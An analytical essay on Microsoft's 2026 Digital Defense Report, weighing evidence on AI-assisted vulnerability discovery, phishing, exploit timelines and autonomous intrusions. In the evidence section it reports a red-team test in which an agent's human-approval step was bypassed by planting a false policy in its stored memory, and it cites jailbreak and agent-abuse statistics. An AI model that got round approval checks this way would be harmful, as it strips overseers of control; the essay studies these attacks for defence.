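# AI-driven vulnerability discovery, phishing and autonomous intrusion in Microsoft's October 2026 report

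## What Microsoft's report is and what its evidence consists of

The Microsoft Digital Defense Report is a yearly survey of attacks on computer systems and the defences against them. Microsoft compiles it from security data its products collect, break-ins its staff investigate, its own test attacks and other organizations' findings. The series grew out of the older Security Intelligence Report, according to Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025). In the blog post announcing the 2025 edition, *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks*, Microsoft counted it as the sixth, so the 2026 edition is the seventh.

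Microsoft published this edition, *Decoding emergence*, on October 1, 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). It is just over a hundred pages long, and the chapter on AI takes up pages 9 to 30. Unless otherwise noted, the data cover July 2025 through June 2026. Figures for "2025" cover July 2024 through June 2025. Terrell Cox, a deputy chief information security officer, and Mike Yeh, a deputy general counsel, signed the opening statement. They think risk now travels through the links between companies, their suppliers, their cloud services and their user accounts, and they call AI "one example of this transformation".

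Microsoft claims that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, lets attackers launch more of them, and has begun to carry out parts of attacks on its own. "None of these represent new attack methods," the company's researchers write in a passage quoted by James Coker of Infosecurity Magazine in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (2026). They say the problem is speed and scale. They also say that attackers are benefiting from AI before defenders are, which is harder to establish.

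The wording on speed is loose. Cox and Yeh write that AI has compressed "the security cycle from days to minutes". In Coker's account, the same phrase refers only to what attackers do once they are inside a network. In a companion article that Microsoft (2026) published the same day, two other executives, Tanmay Ganacharya and Wes Malaby, use "days to seconds" for portions of an attack. Minutes and seconds differ by a factor of sixty, so it seems best to read the phrase as a general claim that AI has made things faster and to look elsewhere for measurements.

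The 2025 edition gave AI less prominence. In it, Amy Hogan-Burney and Igor Tsyganskiy of Microsoft (2025) wrote that the adoption of AI by defenders and attackers "benefits both sides". They already listed most of the uses that appear again in 2026, including the search for software flaws, phishing, malware and automated movement through a victim's network, and described AI agents that adapt their tactics as they go. But AI came eighth and ninth among that edition's ten takeaways, below data theft and destructive attacks in the cloud, whereas it comes first and second in 2026. Microsoft still says in the first 2026 takeaway that the same capabilities can strengthen defence. The list of attackers' uses for AI has barely grown, and the new element is the weight Microsoft puts on speed and on agents that act with little human help.

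### An ordinary attack, stage by stage

A company might run a web server for its customers and an email account for each employee. An attacker who wants its money or data has to find a way in, get in, look around, and then steal or extort something.

Attackers often get in through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Publicly catalogued vulnerabilities are called CVEs, for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and each has its own number. To use a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, a working method or program that takes advantage of it. Turning knowledge of a flaw into an exploit usable in attacks is called weaponization. The software's maker responds by releasing a patch, an update that removes the flaw, but it protects only the customers who install it. Some attackers pick a victim first and look for a flaw,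 while others start with a flaw and scan the internet for anyone who has it. Microsoft reports that attackers use AI to look for flaws, and Coker writes that they use models to search source code, binaries (the compiled form in which programs run) and the systems that serve AI models to users.

Initial access is the step in which the attacker first gets into the company's systems. The attacker can exploit the web server or use phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving up credentials or running harmful files. AI lets attackers tailor phishing messages to many recipients at once. An attacker can instead buy a login on a criminal market supplied by infostealers, programs that collect saved passwords and the tokens that keep a browser signed in. Microsoft wrote in its 2025 edition that adversaries increasingly "aren't breaking in, they're logging in". Attackers also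 use AI to write malware, or software built to do harm, which they can use at this stage or later.

The first machine or account an attacker breaks into is seldom the one they want. Post-compromise activity is everything they do after entry, including finding more credentials, spreading to other machines (lateral movement), locating valuable data and copying it out. Coker's "days to minutes" applies to finding credentials, spreading and removing data. Some of the most useful accounts belong to programs rather than people. A service principal, for example, is an identity that a program uses to sign in to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft warned in 2025 that attackers were turning to program identities because companies often give them high privileges and guard them weakly.

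The last stage of an attack is the payoff. In a ransomware attack, the attacker encrypts the company's files and demands payment to unlock them, and many attackers also threaten to publish what they copied. According to the announcement of the 2025 edition, attackers sought to steal data in 80% of the incidents Microsoft's teams investigated, and extortion or ransomware drove at least 52% of attacks with a known motive, compared with 4% for espionage alone.

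Different groups can carry out different steps. Cox and Yeh describe a trade in which access brokers sell entry to ransomware operators, with separate suppliers for stolen credentials and for malware. Other groups run the whole sequence themselves. Storm-1175, for example, exploited vulnerabilities in web-facing systems and then deployed a ransomware called Medusa. Microsoft gives temporary Storm numbers to groups of attackers it has not fully identified.

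In most of these stages, a person can use AI as a tool when needed. An AI agent, by contrast, is a model that uses tools over many steps towards a goal and chooses each step based on the last result. An autonomous intrusion is a break-in in which an agent chooses and carries out the steps without a person directing it. Such cases are still rare. *The CISO Cheat Sheet to Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2026* (Microsoft, 2026), an employee's summary for chief information security officers, states that the volume of AI-orchestrated activity remains low and that people still meaningfully direct most complex intrusions.

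### Four kinds of evidence

Microsoft draws on four quite different sources for these claims, so it helps to check which one a given number or case in the report came from.

The largest by far is telemetry, the security data that Microsoft's products collect automatically from customers' systems. It comes from business services such as the Azure cloud and Microsoft 365 and from consumer ones such as Xbox and Bing, as Virtualization Review points out. The daily totals that Microsoft printed in the two latest editions are these:

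| Per day | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Security signals processed | more than 100 trillion | more than 165 trillion |
| Emails screened | 5 billion | 5.2 billion |
| New malware files blocked | 4.5 million | about 4.7 million |
| Identity risk detections analyzed | 38 million | 31 million |

Microsoft's 165 trillion signals a day, or about 1.9 billion every second, presumably include a great deal of harmless activity and are not a count of attacks. The total can rise because Microsoft gains customers or logs more events. It rose by roughly two thirds in a year, while emails and blocked malware rose by about 4% and identity risk detections (alerts about suspicious sign-ins or accounts) fell by almost a fifth.

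Telemetry from billions of emails a day is good for detecting trends, because at that scale a shift in what attackers send is unlikely to be a sampling fluke. It is poor evidence of whether AI played any part in the shift, because a phishing email or malicious file does not normally record who or what wrote it. An increase in phishing during a year when AI tools improved could therefore have been caused by AI or by other factors.

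Microsoft has more direct telemetry on attacks that target AI, drawn from AI systems that customers run on Azure. According to Microsoft's cheat sheet, malicious link injection made up 52% of these attacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) 16%, abuse of tools and agents 12%, and abuse of identities and credentials 10%. These figures provide little evidence about attacks that use AI.

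Incident investigations cover fewer attacks than telemetry does, but in more detail. Microsoft's responders can reconstruct the order of events in a break-in, see which account the intruder used and when, and sometimes recover the intruder's scripts. If an AI agent ran the intrusion, evidence of it would most likely turn up here. But the 80% figure for data theft comes from what Microsoft calls "reactive engagements", cases its staff took on after trouble had started. Companies that call in Microsoft after a serious break-in are not a random sample of all companies, and attacks that failed early or went unnoticed rarely appear in these cases.

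Press accounts can blur the line between telemetry and incident response investigations. Coker attributes the 2026 shares of incidents by method of entry to "Microsoft telemetry", while Microsoft credited the equivalent shares in its 2025 edition to incident response investigations. The method may have changed, or "telemetry" may be a loose term here. Comparing a percentage of investigated break-ins with a percentage of automatic detections would be a mistake because they have different denominators.

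A red team is a group of specialists who attack their own organization's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Microsoft's red team tested AI agents that must ask a person for approval before they act. In some tests people ignored the approval prompts, and in others the testers bypassed them by planting a false policy in the agent's stored memory. Such tests show that an attack works on a given system, but not how often criminals use it, or whether they use it at all. The team's most useful contribution to the argument is a judgement from experience, repeated in the cheat sheet, that AI greatly reduces the effort of finding and exploiting existing attack paths but does not create a new class of attack.

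Microsoft took the rest of its evidence from other organizations. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, supplied the case of an espionage campaign in late 2025 that AI helped to orchestrate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supplied a laboratory result on simulated network attacks. Sysdig, a cloud security company, documented an automated ransomware attack that it named JADEPUFFER, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities that Microsoft cites. These sources fill gaps in Microsoft's own data. For example, Anthropic can see what a user asked its model to do, which Microsoft cannot learn from its email filters. But Microsoft does not confirm a finding by repeating it, and the finding's original limits still apply. CISA's catalogue records that attackers used a flaw but not whether AI helped them,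 and JADEPUFFER dates from July 2026, just after the reporting period closed.

These borrowed findings are few, but Microsoft's account of growing autonomy relies heavily on them. In this account, AI assists a campaign in late 2025, models complete whole attacks in laboratories in spring 2026, and autonomous attacks appear in the real world in July. The evidence for the first step comes from Anthropic, the UK institute's test supports the second, and the leading case for the third is Sysdig's. Microsoft adds useful first-hand evidence by reporting that it has itself seen AI-orchestrated intrusions that share elements with JADEPUFFER. Its 165 trillion daily signals add very little support here, because they are much better evidence for what it reports about the volume of attacks than for what it reports about AI.

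### Whose systems, and whose products

Microsoft's data comes mainly from its own customers, an enormous group, and this affects some of the results. Coker reports that the United States received 25.5% of attacks, followed by Israel with 7.6% and Ukraine with 4.8%. Microsoft's own page more carefully labels these "countries where customers are most frequently impacted". A country can rank high because attackers favour it or because Microsoft has many customers there, and the percentages alone don't separate the two. The ranking by sector, where government comes first with 27%, has the same ambiguity. Systems that run no Microsoft products are mostly missing from the data, except where an outside source or an investigation covers them.

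Microsoft also sells the defences it recommends. Its 2026 takeaways urge organizations to control identities tightly, correlate security signals from many systems and protect data as AI gains access to it. Microsoft has a product for each: Entra manages identities, Sentinel gathers and correlates signals, and Purview governs data. The menu above Cox's post introducing the report, *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report* (2026), lists all three, along with links to pricing and free trials. This doesn't make the advice wrong, and people with nothing to sell also routinely recommend multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. But Microsoft's commercial interest does bear on its framing, especially the idea that only AI-based defence can keep up with AI-driven attack, because frightened customers are more likely to buy such a defence.

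Admissions that run against Microsoft's commercial interest deserve more credit, and the clearest is that the volume of AI-orchestrated attacks is low. Another is less clearly against its interest. In a passage about identity weaknesses that Coker quotes, Microsoft writes, "Most of what we exploit there has nothing to do with AI," and blames access rights that are too broad and too loosely enforced. This plays down AI and is probably true, but it also describes the problem that Microsoft sells Entra to solve.

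## AI that finds software vulnerabilities

Discovering a vulnerability means finding a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. People often use the word for other jobs too. Most companies run scanners that compare their installed software with the list of publicly known vulnerabilities (CVEs), which finds missing patches but no new flaws. Confirming a suspected flaw means showing that it is real, usually by building an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. Writing an exploit is harder still, because attackers seldom want only a crash, and turning one into control of the machine takes more work.

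In November 2026, OpenAI described a run in which its AI agents searched the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system behind most web servers, for flaws that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. The agents reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026), which left about 45% of the confirmed flaws without one. The run cost $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts that at roughly $1,280 per exploited flaw and notes that OpenAI used a model it has not released.

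### How the search works

Fuzzing, the older automated method, runs a program on enormous numbers of malformed inputs to see whether any of them crash it. A language model can instead read the code, identify a specific suspected flaw and then check whether it is real. The check is important because models report many flaws that don't exist.

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes one such system, MDASH, short for multi-model agentic scanning harness. The harness is the software that assigns tasks to the models, gives them tools and collects their results. MDASH first indexes the code and works out where outside data can enter. "Auditor" agents then read the promising parts and write up suspected flaws with their evidence. "Debater" agents argue for and against whether an attacker could reach each flaw and benefit from it. The system then merges duplicate reports and tries to build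 an input that triggers the flaw in the running program. For C or C++ programs, it can use a tool that detects when a program accesses memory it shouldn't.

MDASH uses more than 100 specialized agents and several models. A strong model does the hard reasoning, cheaper models do much of the debating, and a second strong model gives an independent opinion. If a debater cannot refute a suspected vulnerability, the system gives that suspicion more weight. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a similar sequence of scout agents, analyst agents, validation, an assessment of exploitability and a patch. Both companies' systems have many steps after the first suspicion, and Microsoft says most of its day-to-day engineering goes into validation.

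One of Microsoft's examples shows why reading code helps. A Windows service that sets up encrypted connections copied a record but not the block of memory it pointed to. Both records then pointed to the same block, and the service released it twice, an error that can let an attacker corrupt memory and run their own code. The evidence was spread across six source files, so no single file looked clearly wrong. The best clue was that the programmers had handled the same situation correctly elsewhere. An attacker could have reached the flaw over the network without a password, and the service ran with some of the highest privileges on the machine. Microsoft patched the flaw in April 2026.

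### What attackers can search

Coker lists source code, binaries and AI serving systems as targets. Source code is the easiest of the three to read, and anyone can download it for open-source software such as Linux. Makers of proprietary software usually ship only the binary, from which the compiler has removed most of the names and comments that help a reader. An attacker can use tools to reconstruct a rough version of the code and give that to a model. Microsoft has the source code for Windows, so its results there probably overstate what an outsider with the same models could do. Outsiders don't have this disadvantage on Linux.

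AI serving systems are a newer target. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), a study of disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026, counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software. More than 1,500 of them were disclosed in 2026, including 782 in frameworks for building and coordinating agents. Another 212 were in software that runs models and answers requests to them, and nearly a quarter of those involved interfaces that required no login or flaws that let an outsider send requests through the server. But Google has confirmed attacks on only a handful. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, adds that Google has yet to see a zero-day (a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch exists) used against AI infrastructure.

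There is little public evidence of attackers using AI on zero-days. In May 2026 Google described an exploit that criminals had developed with AI and planned to use in a wide-scale attack, and said its discovery of the exploit may have stopped them. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, as saying that for every such case "there are probably many more out there". This is a guess, but a reasonable one, since attackers have every reason to hide how they found a flaw. Axios also reports that North Korean and Chinese state groups are experimenting with AI to exploit vulnerabilities. Detailed evidence of how well AI discovery works comes from defenders, who publish their results.

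### Microsoft's own search in Windows and Linux

Microsoft announced MDASH in May 2026 with several results. The most valuable is a list of 16 new CVEs in Windows networking and authentication software. Four were critical flaws that allowed remote code execution, meaning that an attacker elsewhere on the network could run their own code on the machine. Attackers could reach most of the 16 without credentials. The flaws were not on any public list to copy from, and the code was some of the most heavily reviewed that Microsoft has. The list does not show how many false alarms Microsoft's experts had to sort through to find these flaws.

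Microsoft also tested MDASH on a small device driver that it uses in job interviews for security researchers. Its staff had planted 21 vulnerabilities in the driver, and MDASH found all of them with no false alarms. The model could not have memorized the answers, because Microsoft had never published the code. But the result comes from a single run, and planted mistakes in a sample driver may be easier to spot than accidental ones in a large operating system.

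Microsoft also ran MDASH on old, unpatched versions of two Windows components to see whether it would rediscover flaws confirmed over five years. It recovered 96% of 28 cases in one component and all 7 in the other. These recall figures measure how many known flaws the system found, not how much else it flagged. Microsoft warns that they do not predict the rate at which MDASH will find future flaws. Microsoft also built the agents by studying past CVEs and their patches, which made the test easier if those included some of the 35 test cases. For the component with 28 cases, engineers had also written a plugin that builds the right kind of test file, so the result there is partly due to their work.

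The result in Microsoft's headline was an 88.45% score on CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities. This result is the least informative about discovery because CyberGym tests whether a system can confirm a known flaw. The system is given the vulnerable code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it.

By June, engineering teams for Windows, Azure and Microsoft's identity systems were using MDASH in their regular work, according to Microsoft (2026). FORGE Lab (Frontier Offensive Research & Generative Exploitation) now conducts the research, and its leader, Taesoo Kim, gave an interview about it in Microsoft's *From research to reality*. In October, Kim (2026) described in *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* how the lab was extending its work from Windows to the Linux kernel.

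A month later, Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, counted 59 reports sent to the kernel's developers, 33 assigned CVEs and 38 fixes merged into the official code. The lab also demonstrated eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The 38 fixes, which make up 64% of the reports, are more persuasive than anything in the May announcement because Linux developers outside the lab had to accept them. The remaining reports aren't necessarily false alarms, since some fixes may have been waiting for review.

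Microsoft's 59 and OpenAI's 948 count different things, so they don't show that OpenAI's system is sixteen times better. Zhang counts reports sent to the kernel's developers, while OpenAI counts flaws that its own pipeline validated and exploited in a $1.2 million run.

FORGE Lab has also tried a harder target, Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reports that the lab used Hyenas, a research version of MDASH, to find such errors in Rust's core libraries. Some could be triggered by code that uses only the part of the language meant to be safe. The errors came from misplaced trust in "unsafe" code, sections where a programmer switches off some of Rust's automatic checks and takes responsibility for doing them by hand.

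### Better at finding, or better at exploiting?

These results show that AI can find serious flaws, but not whether the newest models are much better at it than older ones, which matters for Microsoft's claim of acceleration. The most closely examined case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered the public evidence on the model in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached different conclusions about its ability to find vulnerabilities and its ability to exploit them.

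The jump in ability to exploit vulnerabilities was clear. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally capable, partly because testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several tests.

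Epoch had no comparable benchmark for finding vulnerabilities that still had room for higher scores, so it counted the CVEs rated high or critical in severity at 21 notable organizations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch could not separate the effect of the new model from that of increased spending. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project, and organizations that suddenly spend that much on looking for flaws will find more of them even with last year's model.

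A few smaller pieces of evidence suggest that older models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. The startup AISLE says that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although this is easier when someone has already picked out the right code. In early 2026, before Mythos Preview came out, Google used its Gemini model to search the Chrome browser's code and found a flaw that had been there for more than 13 years. Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability, of low severity, in curl, a widely used data-transfer library that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners. It also raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it outperformed the earlier tools.

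The result comes from one unusually clean library, so it might only mean that few flaws were left to find. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in discovery probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. Skill at writing exploits helps here, because the model can test whether a suspected flaw is real by trying to exploit it. For a team with limited time, a better-filtered list of candidates could be as useful as a longer one.

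Since Epoch's June review, OpenAI has listed "Stronger models find more vulnerabilities" among the findings of its November run. This is closer to the comparison Epoch was missing, and it would settle the question if the weaker and stronger models had the same budget.

### What kind of flaws AI finds

Google's study also compared the flaws that AI finds with the rest. Of the vulnerabilities it judged likely to be AI discoveries, 50% allowed remote code execution, against 26% of the others. Google also applied its own risk ratings, which differ from the standard severity scores:

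| Google's rating | Likely found by AI | Other vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Remainder | about 3% | about 3% |

The remainder, presumably the vulnerabilities rated high or critical, is the same size in both groups. So the AI discoveries are less often trivial but, by Google's ratings, no more often among the most severe.

According to Mascellino, Google attributes the difference to researchers aiming their agents at critical infrastructure instead of scanning broadly. A human team with the same targets might well find a similar mix, so the difference doesn't show that AI is especially good at finding dangerous flaws. The division between flaws found by AI and other flaws is also uncertain. Markovic (2026) points out in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that CVE records have no standard label for AI discoveries,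 and that cloud companies often fix such flaws without requesting a CVE. People may also be quicker to credit AI for an impressive find than for a dull one, which would raise the share of serious flaws in the AI group.

The security firm VulnCheck found that, through the first half of 2026, AI-discovered vulnerabilities were no more or less likely to be exploited than others, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, puts the share exploited at 1%. Google saw attackers exploit a smaller share, 0.23%, of all vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck found no such gap within its own data, so the two organizations are probably counting exploitation differently.

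### Has the number of vulnerabilities doubled?

Microsoft's broadest evidence for faster discovery is the number of CVEs. Ganacharya and Malaby of Microsoft write that nearly 40,000 appeared in the first half of 2026, "putting the year on track to roughly double". The cheat sheet for security chiefs gives a full-year estimate of 72,000.

The estimate of 72,000 CVEs for 2026 is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's first-half figure. It would be a 50% increase on the roughly 48,000 entries the CVE programme published in 2025, but it would require fewer CVEs in the second half of 2026 than in the first, even though monthly numbers were rising. Google counted 5,045 disclosures in January, 10,477 in July and 10,740 in August. Adding Google's July and August counts to Microsoft's first-half figure gives about 61,000 by the end of August. At that pace, the total would reach 72,000 about a month later.

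| Assumption | CVEs in 2026 | Compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate in Microsoft's cheat sheet | 72,000 | 1.5 times |
| Second half equals the first | about 80,000 | 1.7 times |
| August's pace holds until December | about 104,000 | 2.2 times |

"Roughly double" therefore looks right, and 72,000 looks like an outdated forecast from earlier in the year. The last row combines Microsoft's count with Google's, and their methods may differ a little, but not by enough to make the lower estimate correct.

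A CVE count measures how many flaws people found and registered. It can rise because AI finds more flaws, because more people are looking, or because there is more software to search. The timing and the results from Microsoft and OpenAI make AI a likely cause of much of the increase. But attackers exploit few of these flaws, about one in 431 based on Google's figure of 0.23%.

### Did AI discovery cause more break-ins?

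In Microsoft's 2026 data, attackers got in by exploiting a public-facing application, such as a web server or a remote-access system, in 24% of incidents, up from 15% in 2025. Coker reports that the increase is "likely linked to attackers' use of AI tools for vulnerability discovery". Even if AI finds more flaws and attackers have AI, that is weak evidence that they are breaking in through flaws their AI found.

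The share of such break-ins could have risen without a single extra attack if other kinds of incident had become rarer. For example, 15 break-ins make up 15% of 100 incidents but 24% of about 62. The categories may also have changed. In the same data, phishing rose from 7% to 23% while social engineering, which normally includes phishing, fell from 15% to 7%. That is hard to explain unless Microsoft defines the two in an unusual way or changed how it sorts cases.

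More importantly, attackers can exploit a public-facing application without discovering anything, by using an n-day, a flaw that is already public but that many organizations have not yet patched. Most of the growth in exploitation seems to come from n-days, according to Google's figures. Attackers exploited an average of 10.5 vulnerabilities a month in 2025 and about 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days accounted for 8 of the monthly total in 2025 and 11 in 2026, so n-days rose from about 2.5 to about 7. Google thinks AI may have helped here too, by analyzing patches and published exploit code, but that is weaponization of a known flaw. Zero-days jumped to 22 in August 2026, after Microsoft's reporting period ended. If that rate lasts, it would be better evidence that attackers are discovering more flaws themselves.

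Microsoft says that in the AI-orchestrated intrusions it has observed, attackers consistently got in through internet-exposed services running software with known vulnerabilities. This also suggests that AI-driven discovery was not contributing to these attacks, because at least some of them would then probably have begun with an unknown flaw.

AI discovery could also have contributed less directly. In early 2026 an AI research agent from the firm Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which organizations use to manage their most sensitive machines. Google saw six separate clusters of attackers exploit the flaw within a week of its disclosure. The AI was working for defenders, but its discovery still led to break-ins through a public-facing application because attackers learned of the flaw from the disclosure. A burst of incidents like this, from one flaw in a popular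 product, can push up a year's percentage. Google calls confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator and not yet a trend.

AI probably helped some attackers exploit these applications, and it may well account for part of the rise. The evidence that they used it to discover the flaws is much weaker. Microsoft could test that claim with records its investigators may already hold. It would need to publish the number of incidents as well as the percentages, and say which vulnerability the intruder used in each case and whether it was public on the day of the break-in. If most of the rise came from n-days, flaws that were already public, that would count against discovery by attackers. For the zero-days, Microsoft could look for traces of AI use in the attackers' tools, or for records from the AI companies whose models they used. Monthly figures would also help, because Mythos Preview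 appeared only in the last three months of Microsoft's reporting year, so it couldn't explain a rise that was complete by the previous autumn.

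## How fast attackers exploit flaws and how fast organizations patch them

Once a flaw becomes public, attackers need a working exploit and a way to find victims, while every organization that runs the software needs to install the patch. Most of the recent growth in exploitation seems to come from flaws that were already public, so it matters a great deal whether organizations patch before attackers are ready. Microsoft gives several figures for how quickly attackers move, which press accounts tend to conflate even though they measure different things.

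### Four clocks

Microsoft's cheat sheet for security chiefs contains four of these figures:

| What happens | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | someone discovers the flaw "in the wild" | a usable exploit exists | median below 24 hours |
| Exploitation | the flaw becomes public | attackers first use it | single-digit days |
| Attack on a new cloud container | the container starts | the first exploit attempt arrives | median 5.3 hours |
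| Ransomware | the attacker breaks in | the ransomware runs | as little as 24 hours |

The weaponization figure is the hardest to interpret. DIGIT's *Microsoft reveals how quickly AI is weaponising vulnerabilities* (2026) puts it even lower, at "well below 24 hours". "In the wild" usually means in real attacks, but a flaw that turns up in real attacks already has an exploit, so Microsoft is probably measuring from when somebody other than the software's maker learns of the flaw. The end point is also easy to get wrong. WinFuture's *Microsoft warnt* (2026), a German news article, gives the time until attackers exploit the flaw in practice. But an exploit can exist for days before anyone attacks with it, so weaponization within hours and exploitation within days can both be true of the same flaw.

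A container is a packaged program that a company can start in the cloud within seconds. The 5.3 hours mostly reflect how often attackers' automated scans reach a new machine. The attackers don't need a new flaw or to know who owns the machine, and their first attempt may target software that the container doesn't run. Microsoft's web page for the report seems to give the same figure, but as an average for "exposed cloud workloads". An average could be much higher than a median, because a few containers that go unattacked for weeks would raise it.

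Storm-1175's record time from break-in to ransomware is 24 hours, but many of its attacks took five to six days, according to Microsoft's *Storm-1175 focuses gaze on vulnerable web-facing assets in high-tempo Medusa ransomware operations* (2026). The group has recently hit healthcare organizations especially hard, as well as schools, finance firms and professional services firms in Australia, Britain and the United States. Microsoft has seen it exploit more than 16 vulnerabilities since 2023, including a 2026 flaw in BeyondTrust's software that is apparently the same one Hacktron's AI agent found.

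Storm-1175's fastest exploitation of a newly disclosed flaw also took one day. A flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, became public on April 24, 2025, and the group was exploiting it on April 25. The headline of Hackread's *Storm-1175 Deploys Medusa Ransomware Within 24 Hours of Flaw Disclosure* confuses this record with the group's fastest time from break-in to ransomware. If both had occurred in the same attack, the ransomware would have arrived about two days after disclosure. With the group's more usual five to six days inside the network, it would have taken about a week.

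Neither record is good evidence that AI speeds up attacks. The SAP attack came before Microsoft's 2026 reporting year began, and Microsoft lists no AI tools among those Storm-1175 uses. The group has also used at least three zero-days, two of them a week before disclosure. Microsoft suggests that it may have improved its skills or bought exploits from brokers. Other criminals who use Medusa may be just as quick. *Medusa Ransomware Hits 500-Plus Victims* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a US federal warning that Medusa attackers can exploit new flaws within 24 hours of their release.

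### The flaws that the median leaves out

Microsoft's median weaponization time of less than 24 hours can cover only flaws that somebody weaponized, because a flaw without an exploit has no such time. A company therefore can't use it to predict how soon attackers will have an exploit for the next flaw it hears about. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 flaws and attackers weaponize ten of them, six in less than a day. The median for the ten is below 24 hours, but only 0.6% of the published flaws have an exploit within a day.

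The cut-off date can shorten the median further. If data collection stopped at the end of June 2026, a flaw from early June could enter the sample only if attackers weaponized it within a few weeks. This bias gets worse when the number of new flaws is rising, as it was in 2026, because a larger share of them are recent. Microsoft could avoid it by following every flaw for the same period, such as 90 days, and reporting what share attackers had weaponized by then.

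The US government's list of exploited flaws shows how few flaws attackers are known to exploit. CISA set up its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue in 2021 and at the same time ordered federal agencies to patch the listed flaws by set deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. According to Microsoft's cheat sheet, CISA added just over 110 flaws to the catalogue between November 2025 and May 2026, most within a week of disclosure.

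Microsoft's online summary, *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026), reports nearly 40,000 CVEs for the first half of 2026. The pace was slower in late 2025, so about 40,000 is also a fair estimate for the same seven months. CISA added 110 flaws to its catalogue in that time, or roughly one for every 360 published (0.3%). The catalogue is incomplete, since CISA can list only the exploitation it learns about, but its rate of about 16 flaws a month is close to the 18 a month that Google counted in 2026.

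The share of flaws known to have been exploited is similarly low among the most serious flaws and among those in Microsoft's own products. Heaton (2026), in *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, found evidence of exploitation for 626 (1.2%) of 54,012 vulnerabilities with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counts 5,552 flaws in Microsoft's products that the company published up to November 30, 4.7 times as many as in 2025. The number that Microsoft marked as exploited went from 23 to 21, so the share fell from about 2% to 0.4%.

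So the median is a poor guide to flaws in general, but it still matters for the few that attackers want to exploit. A company has to decide what to patch before it knows which flaws attackers will choose. Severity scores help only somewhat. Heaton found that 188 of 1,733 flaws confirmed as exploited scored below 7, a common cut-off for urgent patching. A better warning sign is that anyone can reach the flaw over the internet without a password. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, recommend that defenders weigh the likelihood of exploitation, how exposed the system is and how much damage an attacker could do from it.

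### Other measurements of time to exploit

Several organizations without access to Microsoft's data have measured the time from disclosure to exploitation. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity in the third quarter of 2026. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Rapid7's average as three days. That would be low for a mean if 29% of cases took more than a week, so the figure may be a median, or Rapid7 may count exploitation before disclosure as negative time. Attackers could exploit 34 of the 43 flaws without logging in or needing any action by a user.

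CrowdSec makes free software that detects attacks on servers and shares data about them. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws, all reachable over the internet, from the last quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. Attackers used 36% of the flaws within a day of their publication.

Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, found a much longer delay in the full CISA catalogue, with a median of 242 days between a flaw's publication and its listing.

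| Measurement | Flaws | Within a day | Within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, third quarter of 2026 | 43 | not given | 71% |
| CrowdSec, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 332 | 36% | 63% |
| Heaton, whole CISA catalogue | 1,732 | 13% on or before the day itself | 25% |

Heaton's median delay is 242 days, whereas Microsoft used the same catalogue to show that exploitation is fast. The difference comes largely from the years covered and from what the dates mean. CISA started the catalogue in 2021 and had many older flaws to add. It lists a flaw when it confirms the exploitation, which can be long after the exploitation began. If attackers first used a 2015 flaw in 2015 and CISA listed it in 2021, Heaton's method gives a delay of six years. Rapid7 and CrowdSec are therefore better guides for recent flaws, and Heaton's median is more useful as a reminder that attackers keep using old flaws.

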